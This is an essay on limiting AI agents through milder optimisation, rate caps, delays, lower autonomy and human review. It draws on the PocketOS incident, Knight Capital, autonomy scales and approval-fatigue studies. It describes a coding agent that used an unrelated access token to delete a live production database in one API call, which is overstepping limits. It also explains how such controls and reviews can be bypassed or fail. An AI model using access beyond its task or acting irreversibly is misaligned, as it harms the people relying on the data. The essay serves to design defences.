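Satisficing, an older idea for mild optimisation, means accepting any action that is good enough. A satisficer told to pay 95% of bills on time has no reason to aim for 100%. But it could still choose an extreme action that meets the target, such as building or calling a powerful maximiser, which might be very effective.

MIRI replies that a quantilizer avoids this if building a maximiser would be bizarre by the standards of its base distribution. This reply is weaker now than it was in 2015, because people at work often hand tasks to AI systems, and a distribution based on what they do includes that. If clerks pass 5% of difficult cases to a strongly optimising agent, a quantilizer with *q* at 0.1 could pass on up to 50% of difficult cases. The limit on harm still holds in principle, but the base distribution's expected harm now includes any harm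 the stronger agent might do.

Users may also reject weaker results. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, argues that limited optimisation is unlikely to add enough safety to justify the lost performance, because it restricts all of an agent's planning and execution. The paper describes training that ignores consequences beyond a limited time as more promising, because it removes the reward for elaborate long-term schemes without weakening the agent on short tasks.

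How much users lose from weaker optimisation depends on the proxy. If a computer can check the answer, as with a formal proof, the proxy is nearly the same as the goal and hard optimisation is worthwhile. If the proxy is a reward model, users are better off stopping when true quality peaks, although they may not notice when the system has passed that point. Quality and safety can conflict even before the peak, because each sample after the first raises the upper bound on harm as well as the average true quality. An *n* tuned for the best average answer may therefore not be safe.

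### Comparison with milder reaction conditions

Of the limits so far, this one is most like running a chemical reaction under milder conditions. It changes how the system chooses its actions, without needing to detect dangerous ones. Developers can also adjust the strength of selection in small steps. In the softer version of best-of-*n*, they call this setting a temperature, though unlike in chemistry, a higher temperature makes the selection milder.

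The comparison is weaker for the worst case. Chilling ammonia reduces how much gets into the air when a tank leaks, whereas a quantilizer makes the disastrous action rarer but no less harmful. If every alarm and reviewer failed, the invoice agent could still empty the account on its first decision, although in the example with *q* at 0.1 the chance would be at most one in 100,000. Keeping a small bank balance would limit the loss itself, so it makes sense to combine this with a quantilizer.

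The limit is also easy to remove or get around. Whoever runs the model can change *n* or *q* in a settings file, and a user can ask for several answers and keep the highest-scoring one. With a quantilizer at *q* = 0.1, doing this with ten answers may raise the chance of a harmful answer to 100 times the base rate. A cap on total tokens would make this harder, because each extra answer uses tokens.

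A small *n* in best-of-*n* sampling does not undo the optimisation from training. Developers train current models heavily with reinforcement learning, so even a single response comes from a system already optimised hard for a proxy. Milder selection makes sense only if the trained model is an acceptable starting point.

Weaker selection also does less to remove bad responses. If the score measures harmlessness as well as helpfulness, going from ten samples to one could let more harmful answers reach users. An agent that keeps to what people usually do may also respond badly to an emergency that calls for unusual action.

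## Slowing the rate of action

A company can leave an agent's choice of actions alone and slow the agent down, so that people have more time to step in when something goes wrong. "Slower" can mean three things, which protect against different accidents:

- An action-rate cap limits how many actions with outside effects the agent may take per minute. The company might let the invoice agent send one payment every two minutes.
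- A delay holds each action for a while before it takes effect. The agent can order payments as fast as it likes, but the bank sends each one 24 hours later, and the company can cancel it in the meantime.
- Slower thinking means that the model spreads the same computation over a longer time, for instance on slower hardware.

Slower thinking is different from shorter reasoning, because a model on slow hardware should reach the same decisions, only later. It may also act less often, since each action has to wait for the model, but slow hardware does not reliably limit the rate of action. The model could take an hour to write a short program that then sends a thousand payments in a second.

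### Counting the harm before a stop

If an agent starts doing the wrong thing over and over, the damage depends on its speed and on how long people take to stop it:

harmful actions before a stop = action rate × (time to notice + time to respond)

If noticing and stopping harmful behavior takes one minute, an agent that takes five actions a second will have taken 300 harmful actions by then, and an agent that takes one every ten seconds will have taken 6. To limit the faster agent to 6 without slowing it, someone would have to notice the problem and stop the agent within 1.2 seconds.

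A delay enters the formula in another place. If the stop also cancels every action that is still waiting, then

harmful actions that take effect = action rate × (time to notice + time to respond − delay)

and the result is zero if the delay is longer than the other two times together. For the faster agent, a 30-second delay halves the damage to 150 actions, while a delay of just over a minute prevents it entirely.

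The formula holds only if people take the same time to notice a problem however fast the agent acts, and they don't always. A bookkeeper might notice only once $20,000 is missing. If each bad payment is $1,000, twenty will go out before then, however slowly the agent sends them. The cap then reduces only the number of payments that go out while the bookkeeper is responding.

A rate limit also restricts the number of actions without accounting for how harmful each one is. Slowing a robot arm softens any blow it lands, but a payment to a fraudster costs the same at any speed.

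### One call at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and vehicle records. On Friday 24 April 2026, its coding agent, a Cursor product running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. PocketOS's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent found a mismatch in login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

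To do this, the agent looked for an access token, which works like a password for software, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains, but it gave full control of the account. The agent used it to send one instruction to Railway's API, the interface through which programs control the service. The API deleted the volume, which held the live customer database, without asking for confirmation. According to Crane, this took nine seconds.

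In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab agrees that the token had the widest access possible. Crane complains that every Railway token has this access. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, limited to one workspace or one project, but concedes that Railway did not make it obvious which to choose.

Crane wrote the post about 30 hours after the deletion. At that point the backups seemed to be gone too, because Railway kept them in the same volume as the data. The newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers were arriving at rental companies to collect cars, and the companies had no record of who they were.

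The data still existed, however. Abdelwahab explains that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes after its chief executive contacted Crane. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a two-day wait for recovery, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. The summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* lists significant data loss but doesn't mention the recovery.

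### What would have saved the database

A rate limit would not have helped, though Crane lists the lack of one among the API's faults. The agent needed only one call, and even a cap of one action a day allows that. Slower thinking wouldn't have helped either unless someone was watching, since running the model a hundred times slower would only have turned the nine seconds into 15 minutes.

A delay of an hour would probably have changed the outcome, because Crane was alerting Railway within ten minutes. Railway gave customers who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through the API had no such window.

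A narrower token could also have prevented the deletion, but someone would have had to exclude this action beforehand. The delay would have worked without anyone predicting what the agent might do.

A delay is most useful when an action's damage is visible immediately but becomes permanent only later. If deleting a database takes it offline immediately but keeps its contents for 48 hours, the outage alerts people while they can still restore the data. A pending payment gives no such warning, so the payment for a forged invoice could sit in the invoice agent's queue for 24 hours and then go out without anyone having looked at it.

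Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced the 48-hour window for volume deletions through the API, and Abdelwahab says Railway now delays deleting backups too. The protection may still have gaps. In June, the customer whoszsubham asked Railway to restore a live project they had accidentally deleted from the command line (*Accidentally deleted production project + Postgres*, 2026). A reply, apparently from Railway's staff, said that command-line and API deletions were immediate and permanent and that only deletions through the website had the 48-hour window.

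That contradicts Abdelwahab, who had written that all deletions now had it. The reply may have been wrong, or the change may cover volumes deleted on their own but not those deleted along with their project. Either way, a delay has to cover every route to the action, because an agent may use whichever it finds first.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Rate limits are better suited to accidents in which the damage comes from many actions that each do little harm. Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, had such an accident on 1 August 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened.

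Knight had written new code for the program that sent its orders to the exchanges, but a technician failed to copy it to one of eight servers. That server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when it had filled the customer's order, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere without retesting the function. The new code reused the switch that had turned on the old function, so when customers' orders reached the eighth server, the old function started trading and did not stop when the orders were filled.

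In about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders turned into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions, counting both shares bought and shares sold short, and lost more than $460 million. It made about 1,500 trades a second and lost an average of about $115 on each, which added up to about $10 million a minute.

A cap on trades per second would have been hard to set, because the same program normally handled at least 1% of all trading in US-listed shares. A cap on trades per customer order would have worked better. The faulty server made about 19,000 trades for each order. With a limit of 100 trades per order, it could have made at most 21,200 trades, which would have lost about $2.4 million at the same average loss per trade.

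Knight's staff had about an hour and a half to notice the fault before it did any harm. From 8:01 that morning, Knight's system sent them 97 emails that named the old function in an error message. No one had acted on the emails by the time the market opened at 9:30, because Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff didn't usually read them.

The speed of the trading also slowed the response. Knight's main tool for monitoring risk relied on people to watch it and fell behind when trading was heavy, so its reports became inaccurate just when staff needed them. Technicians then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated the old function on those servers too and made the losses grow faster. People under pressure can therefore make a mistake worse, although Abdelwahab writes that a person who makes a mistake stops and asks for help,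 while an agent tends to keep going.

### Halts and built-in delays

Markets have two broad ways to slow trading. A trading halt stops it in response to a trigger, such as when a share's price moves by more than a set amount. Other measures apply all the time. For example, IEX, a US exchange, delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds, and in a batch auction, an exchange collects orders for a fixed interval and then matches them all at one price.

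A halt is an active safeguard, so it depends on a good trigger. The SEC counted 75 stocks in which Knight's trades made up more than a fifth of the volume and helped move the price by more than 5%. In 37 of those, the price moved by more than 10%. A halt triggered by a 10% price move would probably have left Knight trading in most of the 154 stocks.

Knight's own positions would have been a better trigger. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. At the average pace that morning, the positions would have passed $2 million in about a second.

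Built-in delays are more dependable because they don't need a trigger, but the ones in use would hardly have helped Knight. They are meant to reduce the advantage of the fastest traders, so they are far too short for a person to intervene. A delay of 350 microseconds is about half the average gap between two of Knight's trades. Batch auctions alone wouldn't have stopped the old function either, since it kept sending orders regardless of what happened to the earlier ones.

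An exchange could hold an auction once a minute and check each firm's positions before the next one. This might have limited Knight's loss to around $10 million. The auctions would only allow time for the check, which would stop the losses.

### How AlphaStar played with fewer actions

A rate cap might also make a system less capable. Some of the best measurements of this effect come from AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players command armies in real time. An early version beat two professionals in December 2018. Korzekwa (2019) recounts in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* that many observers complained it had won by controlling the game faster and more precisely than any human could. DeepMind (2019) then set stricter limits with the help of a professional player.

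*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) gives AlphaStar's new limit as about 22 actions per five seconds. A separate layer of software between AlphaStar and the game enforced this limit. AlphaStar still ranked above 99.8% of ranked human players.

They also trained agents under other caps, in a simplified setting with one map and one type of match. The table gives each agent's Elo rating, a scale on which a 400-point lead means winning about ten games for every one lost.

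| Cap, compared with AlphaStar's | Actions per five seconds | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 2 | 1,145 |
| 25% | about 5 | 1,419 |
| 50% | about 11 | 1,536 |
| 100% | about 22 | 1,540 |
| 200% | about 44 | 1,411 |
| No cap | no limit | 1,392 |

Halving the number of permitted actions barely weakened the agent. With a tenth of the normal number, it would lose about ten games in eleven to the agent with the normal cap, but it was still far stronger than the game's best built-in opponent, which was rated 603. Removing the cap also made the agent weaker. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that the uncapped agent may have spent its training perfecting fast manoeuvres instead of learning a variety of strategies.

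These agents learned to play under their caps, so the results don't show what happens when someone slows down a finished system, but they suggest that a moderate rate cap can leave performance mostly intact. An agent that loses little useful ability probably loses little harmful ability either. The cap limits how much the agent does before someone stops it, but it doesn't make the agent choose its actions any less well.

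An agent may also do more with each action. One StarCraft command can move any number of a player's units, and one typed command can delete a thousand files. A company should therefore count effects, such as payments or deleted records, as well as commands.

### Whether waiting improves judgement

Recent experiments suggest that a delay meant to give people time to think does little by itself. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 240 people writing or advice tasks and an AI assistant that waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds before it began to answer. The length of the wait made no clear difference to how people used the assistant, such as how many requests they made. But people who waited only 2 seconds rated the answers as less thoughtful and less useful than people who waited longer did.

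The delay was artificial, so the model did no extra thinking during the longer wait, but many participants took it as a sign of deliberation. If reviewers react the same way to an agent's proposed actions, a delay could make them trust the agent more without making them check any better. This is only a possibility, because the experiment measured impressions and not accuracy.

Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing judgement in *Who Thinks First?*. They asked 398 people to write a short essay on the four-day working week and then, without help, to find errors in eight AI-written passages. One group could have the AI write text for the essay from the start. A second group had to state a position and a supporting argument before the AI would write anything for them. A third group had to wait for the AI as long as members of the second group had, regardless of what they had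 written by then. A fourth group had no AI.

The second group found errors about as accurately as the third, but was faster and better at identifying the type of each error. Su and colleagues conclude that doing some of the work first had benefits that waiting didn't. However, they recruited the third group later instead of assigning people to it at random, which weakens the comparison. The task was also quite different from checking an agent's actions.

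For the invoice agent, this suggests giving the reviewer a task during the delay. A clerk could look up the supplier's account number before seeing the one the agent proposes to pay. If a 24-hour hold only displays a list of pending payments, the reviewer may overlook it, as Knight's staff overlooked the 97 emails.

### Fast attacks and the action envelope

Agents can do much office work more slowly with little loss, even though people often use them for their speed. If a company pays 200 invoices in an eight-hour day, an agent limited to one payment every two minutes can still pay them all that day. If the agent starts making bad payments and staff take an hour to notice and stop it, the cap limits the damage to 30 payments, compared with 3,600 for an agent that sends one a second. Even a day's delay does little harm if the bills aren't due for weeks.

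The objection is much stronger in computer security, where the attacker sets the pace and a slow response is itself a hazard. The same formula applies, but now the attacker does the damage and the AI agent has to stop it. If an intruder is copying 100 customer records a second, a defending agent that has to wait ten minutes for permission to disconnect the machine will lose 60,000 records, while one that disconnects it within two seconds will lose 200.

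In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) accepts that some defences have to run faster than anyone can approve them, and expects companies to remove an approval step that gets in the way. Ghanem proposes making the human decision earlier. An accountable person sets an "action envelope", which defines the actions the machine may take at full speed and the limits on them. Every action inside the envelope must be reversible within a time the organisation can tolerate, and people review it afterwards. An action outside the envelope waits for approval, and if it can't wait, the machine may not take it.

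The envelope could include disconnecting an infected computer, since someone can reconnect it, but not wiping its disk. Abdelwahab sums up a similar policy at Railway as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast".

This seems a better rule than one speed for everything, but it relies on someone correctly sorting the actions in advance. The agent can't be trusted to do this. When Crane asked the PocketOS agent to explain itself, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but an envelope has to work even when an agent makes the error described.

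Reversible actions can also do serious harm in large numbers. Knight Capital lost $460 million even though it could sell the shares it had bought. An agent that disconnected every computer in a hospital would cause an emergency even if staff could reconnect them all within an hour, and an attacker might try to provoke it into doing so. The agent's envelope of permitted actions therefore needs its own rate cap, such as five computers in ten minutes, after which a person has to decide whether to disconnect more.

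### When nobody responds

These measures do little to reduce the worst outcome if every alarm and reviewer fails, which is the first of the four questions. If nobody ever responds, a delay only postpones the harm, and the database disappears after 48 hours instead of at once. A rate cap does slightly better because it limits the harm per hour, but the total keeps growing for as long as the agent runs. To limit the total, the company also needs a cap on the number of actions in a run, or a small bank balance.

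The mechanisms for slowing an AI system are as simple as a token counter. The weak part is the person or program that has to use the extra time. In chemical engineering terms, the slowing is close to a passive safeguard, but the protection as a whole is active or procedural because it depends on that person or program to respond.

Both limits are usually as easy to lift as a token cap, and an agent may avoid one without changing any settings. Railway's delay did not apply to the PocketOS agent because it used the API. A company that caps each agent at one action every ten seconds but runs fifty agents still allows five actions a second. It is therefore safer for the bank or hosting service to enforce the limit, since it can cover all the agents together, than to put the limit in each agent's instructions.

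Slowing an agent creates hazards besides weaker defence. A pending action can go out of date, as when a clerk pays an urgent bill by hand and the agent's payment for the same bill goes through the next day. Delaying deletions also keeps data that someone may have good reason to erase at once, such as a customer's medical file that an employee has published by mistake.

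## Giving an agent less autonomy

A delay gives people time to step in, but the agent carries on if they don't. A company can instead set up the agent so that it can't finish its work without a person. The invoice agent might need a clerk's approval for each payment, or it might prepare the payments and leave the clerk to send them. Either change lowers the agent's autonomy level, which is how far it operates without a person's involvement.

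### Five levels for one task

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability, although people often assume that the two increase together. For example, an excellent agent that has to consult its user before every action has less autonomy than a weak one that does a simple job alone.

They describe five levels, each named after the user's role. They illustrate every level with the same agent and the same request for help working out how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

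1. At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans and does the research. The agent suggests search terms, summarises a report at the click of a button and completes lines of code while the user analyses data.
2. At level 2 the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work. The user can take over the agent's part at any time, for instance if it starts citing references that don't exist.
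3. At level 3 the user is a consultant. The agent plans and does the work, and asks the user which topics to explore and whether its sources are reliable. The user can pause it and request changes, but may have no way to take over.
4. At level 4 the user is an approver, and the agent asks only when the consequences are serious. For this request, that might mean buying an expensive dataset.
5. At level 5 the user is an observer, who can do little except watch or shut the agent down.

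The user in this scheme can be another AI agent, so an agent that asks permission for everything has a low level of autonomy even if a second agent grants the permission and no person ever checks. To judge safety, a company would need to know how much of the whole arrangement runs without people.

### Two other scales

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the levels engineers use for self-driving cars into a scale from 0, where the system can act only as someone dictates, to 5, where it does everything without oversight. The paper separately rates an agent's "efficacy", meaning how much it can affect its surroundings. An AI that recommends trades has less efficacy than one that executes them. Efficacy also depends on the setting, so an agent with slight control over physical objects gets the same rating as one with complete control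 of a simulation.

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme from the oil company ExxonMobil. Reviewers first rate what a system can do, from C1 to C5, which sets the highest autonomy it could have. They then use the risk to decide how much autonomy to allow, from A1 to A5. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, the developers have to redesign the system.

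ExxonMobil runs two of its systems one level of autonomy below what they could manage. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It could do the whole job alone, but a person approves the important steps because a bad repair can corrupt other systems. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out tasks, but it only gives advice because a wrong choice of equipment is hard to undo once the equipment is down a well. Zheng and colleagues add that outsiders can't easily check this system's conclusions, whereas the repaired data can be compared with the original records.

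The same level number can mean different amounts of autonomy on these scales. At level 4 in Feng and colleagues' scheme, a clerk would still approve the invoice agent's most consequential payments, but at A4 in ExxonMobil's scheme, people set the goals and limits beforehand and approve no individual actions, even irreversible ones. A company that orders a "level 4" agent should therefore ask which actions will need a person's approval.

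### The case against full autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond constraints set in advance. They collected claims about agents from products, industry surveys and news articles, and sorted the possible benefits and risks under 14 values, such as efficiency and privacy. More autonomy could make people more efficient, or leave them with more errors to fix. They concluded that the risks to safety, security and privacy grow as people give up control.

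Their main reason is that people can write guardrails only for what they foresee, while an agent that writes its own code can create processes those guardrails don't cover. Steps that look safe one at a time may also combine to cause harm. As a warning, they cite a false alarm in 1980, when US computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were approaching. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems.

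Mitchell and colleagues also discuss opposing views. Some researchers think fully autonomous agents would help explain human intelligence, or make up for human error and irrationality. Others expect artificial general intelligence to be fully autonomous by nature, and argue that a ban on full autonomy would rule out a technology that could help with problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should keep some control even over such a system, and they see no clear benefit in giving up all of it.

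Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mostly agree with the argument against full autonomy, but they would allow an exception for a system with contained effects, reliably aligned behaviour and very limited abilities. This exception seems right, because an agent that can write and run any code on a sealed test computer is highly autonomous but can affect almost nothing outside it. The argument is strongest for agents that can also affect things people care about.

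A harder objection is that "some control" may provide very little protection. The people who caught the false alarm had a second source of information, while someone who clicks "approve" on an agent's command often has only the command itself. Mitchell and colleagues classify the risks but don't measure them, so their analysis can't show how much a given amount of human involvement protects people.

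### The half-life of an agent

A simple model gives a rough idea of what a review can add. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used data from METR on how often agents complete tasks of different lengths. Ord proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, with minutes measured by how long a person would need. Its chance of success then falls like the radioactivity of a decaying element:

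chance of success = 2<sup>−*t*/*h*</sup>

Here *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the agent's half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, had a half-life of about an hour. Under the formula, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so the model would complete a two-hour task 25% of the time and a four-hour task about 6% of the time.

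Suppose a company divides a task into *k* equal pieces. The agent's chance of success on each piece is 2<sup>−*t*/(*kh*)</sup>, which is higher than its chance on the whole task. But it has to get every piece right, and multiplying the *k* chances together gives 2<sup>−*t*/*h*</sup>, the same as for the whole task. In Ord's example, one 60-minute task is exactly as hard as six 10-minute tasks. Stopping an agent every ten minutes therefore does not raise its chance of success if nobody checks the work.

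### What a review adds

A review helps if the reviewer catches mistakes. Let *p* be the agent's chance of getting a piece right and *c* the chance that the reviewer notices when it is wrong. The agent redoes the piece each time the reviewer rejects it. The piece can come out right on the first try, or on the second after a caught failure, and so on:

*p* + *c*(1 − *p*)*p* + *c*<sup>2</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>2</sup>*p* + … = *p* ÷ (1 − *c*(1 − *p*))

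Suppose the invoice agent has a half-life of two hours and starts a month-end job that would take a clerk four hours. Without review, it succeeds 25% of the time. The table compares one review at the end with a review after each of eight half-hour pieces.

| Chance that the reviewer notices a failure | Success with one review | Success with eight reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 25% |
| 14% | 28% | 30% |
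| 50% | 40% | 49% |
| 90% | 77% | 86% |

The reviewer's attention matters much more than the number of reviews. Frequent reviews mainly save work. With a reviewer who notices 90% of failures, the agent does about 12 hours of work on average if it redoes the whole job after each rejection, but less than 5 hours if it redoes only the rejected pieces. These figures are optimistic because they assume that the reviewer never rejects good work and that the agent is as likely to succeed on a second try as on the first.

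Frequent reviews also limit how much can go wrong before someone looks. If an agent sends a payment every two minutes, it sends 120 between reviews four hours apart, but only 15 between reviews half an hour apart. Reviewing more often helps only if the agent waits for the reviewer and the reviewer notices the problem.

### Whether the failure rate is constant

Later work has cast doubt on the constant failure rate. According to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the tasks that models complete 80% of the time are four to six times shorter than those they complete half the time. A constant rate would make them about three times shorter, so the models fail more often on short tasks than Ord's formula suggests.

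Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, which has an extra number for how the failure rate changes during a task. The rate is constant if this number is 1, falls if it is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people. In February 2026, Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the rate probably falls. But Hamilton's curve fits the data no better than the one METR uses, and the two curves give such different estimates at high success rates that Ord considers any estimate of the 99% time horizon deeply uncertain.

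This affects whether dividing a task is harmless. If the number is 0.6 and the agent starts afresh on each of the eight pieces, its chance of completing the month-end job without review drops from 25% to about 4%, because it keeps returning to the risky early stage. If the number is 1.5, the chance rises from 25% to about 61%. An agent that pauses for a review and then continues with its memory intact may avoid both effects.

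*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a curve like METR's can't show that the failure rate falls during a task. Suppose each task has a constant failure rate per minute, but the rate is higher for some tasks than others. Among long tasks, most successes will come from those with lower rates, so the combined curve flattens as if agents became more reliable the longer they worked. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

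Zhao instead compares repeated runs of the same task. If the failure rate is constant, completing a one-hour task twice is as hard as completing a two-hour task once, but if the rate rises during a task, completing the one-hour task twice is easier. For five leading models in an older METR dataset, two runs of the same task both succeeded more often than they would at a constant failure rate, which suggests that the rate rises during a task.

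The newer data are less clear. Three of the five leading models that Zhao could test in the same way gave that result. In a simpler comparison, limited to tasks that METR had timed people doing, none of the ten models did. Zhao's method also relies on assumptions that can't be checked against the data, and long tasks may simply be disproportionately hard for AI. Testing the same task at several lengths would help settle this. Until then, a constant rate is a reasonable assumption for rough estimates, but a company shouldn't rely on it to predict very high reliability.

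### How much autonomy people grant

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people supervise agents in ordinary use. The company studied whole sessions of Claude Code, its coding agent, and about a million individual tool calls by agents its customers had built. Claude classified the data because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading it.

At the time, Claude Code asked permission for each action unless the user changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.

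Anthropic thinks experienced users still oversee the agent, but by watching and stepping in rather than approving every step. That is plausible, though the study can't show that experienced users catch more errors. In about a third of interruptions, users supplied missing technical information or corrections. Others happened because Claude was slow or because the user already had enough help. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start.

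The typical turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then shortened somewhat. The increase was steady and didn't jump when Anthropic released new models, which supports Feng and colleagues' view that autonomy depends on more than ability.

People were less involved when the work was harder. Among Anthropic's customers' agents, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones. Only 0.8% of all actions appeared irreversible. These figures cover only one company's customers, and about half of the tool calls were for software engineering. Anthropic couldn't see reviews that took place outside its own systems.

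### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

Users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to an Anthropic figure cited in Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*. By August 2026 the rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve.

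Most commands are harmless and deserve approval, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. A controlled experiment that Anthropic describes in the August article is better evidence. A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command.

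Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts.

The testers worked in an artificial setting with nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than people protecting their own data. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was explaining why Claude Code would no longer ask about each action by default. But even if the testers had caught twice as many of the commands, they would have missed nearly three-quarters of them. Willison, who writes a blog about software, also thinks that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe.

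Extra reviews can therefore make the result worse. In the month-end example, one careful review that catches half of all failures gives a 40% chance of success. If eight reviews tire the clerk so much that each catches only 20%, the chance falls to 32%.

People may pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it proposed, compared with 3% of its requests to take a single action. They may have rejected many plans because they preferred another approach, so the difference doesn't show that they noticed more errors, but it does suggest that they read the plans. A plan is also easier to judge than one command in a long series, because it includes the purpose. But approving a plan doesn't protect against an agent that later departs from it.

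How a company presents the review could also matter. In the essay experiment by Su and colleagues, people who did some of the work themselves before using AI identified the type of each error better than people who only waited. A clerk who looks up a supplier's account number before seeing the agent's version can compare the two, just as the staff in 1980 could compare the first warning with a second system.

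### Agents that stop to ask

An agent can also ask people only when it is unsure, which takes up less of their time than asking about everything. In Anthropic's usage study, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stopped more often than users interrupted it. When it stopped, the purpose was to have the user choose between approaches in 35% of cases, and to get approval or confirmation before acting in 11%.

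Anthropic treats stopping to ask as a useful form of oversight and trains Claude to do it, but acknowledges that Claude may not stop at the right moments. An agent can't ask about a mistake it doesn't recognise. The PocketOS agent guessed that its deletion would affect only the test system, and went ahead. If a forged invoice has convinced the invoice agent that a supplier has changed banks, the agent may see no reason to ask.

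*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a less serious case, in which Anthropic had Claude run a small office vending machine for a month. Claude repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost and gave customers steep discounts when they asked, without recognising that they were exploiting it. Asking a manager more questions might have helped, but Claude would first have had to suspect that something was wrong. The paper also finds the EU AI Act's oversight rules ill-suited to agents that work largely alone.

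Users need to know when it is their turn to act. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes research by Shome and colleagues in which some users misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent. Others hesitated to give instructions because they didn't know how much the agent would do. An agent that stops should therefore tell the user what it has done, what it wants to do next and what will happen if nobody answers.

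Having an agent ask when it is unsure is a useful addition to required stops, but it shouldn't replace them, because a required stop applies even when the agent has no doubts. For example, software can hold every payment above $1,000.

### When lower autonomy is more than a procedure

Most human review is a procedural safeguard, and how it fails depends on what happens when nobody responds. If a clerk supervises an invoice agent by watching and interrupting, the agent keeps paying while the clerk is at lunch, whereas payments wait if each one needs the clerk's approval. Requiring approval is better than relying on a plant operator to shut off a reactor's feeds, because the reaction continues if the operator does nothing.

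If an agent must wait for approval, it stops when no one is there to give it, so this protection doesn't depend on anyone following a procedure. Required approval still offers little protection against a clerk who is present but clicks "yes" to everything. The worst outcome is then about as bad as with no review, and it happens only slightly later.

Restricting an agent to giving advice offers stronger protection. If a clerk has to enter every payment by hand, the agent can't cause a thousand payments overnight, even if the clerk believes everything it recommends, because the clerk can't work that fast. This protection comes from taking away the agent's payment tool, so it is a limit on what the agent can do. The clerk can still enter one disastrous payment on bad advice.

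Except in the advice-only case, review works only if someone notices the problem, decides that it matters and refuses. This makes it less dependable than a token counter, but a reviewer can recognise problems that a counter can't, such as a payment to the wrong person that is within every limit.

Users often remove the limit themselves. According to Anthropic's August figures, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched off the permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for typed system commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off. An administrator can lock the setting for a whole organisation, which makes it harder for a tired user to change. Rules that exist only in the agent's instructions are weaker still. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 agent developers at IBM, who typically relied on such rules to define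 what an agent should do. One developer complained that the rules weren't really constraints because an agent could violate them.

Many of those developers reduced risk by giving their agents less autonomy or simpler goals, but were reluctant to when it made the product less valuable. A company under the same pressure may keep the approval step but let it become a formality. People may then trust the agent more because someone supposedly checks its work.

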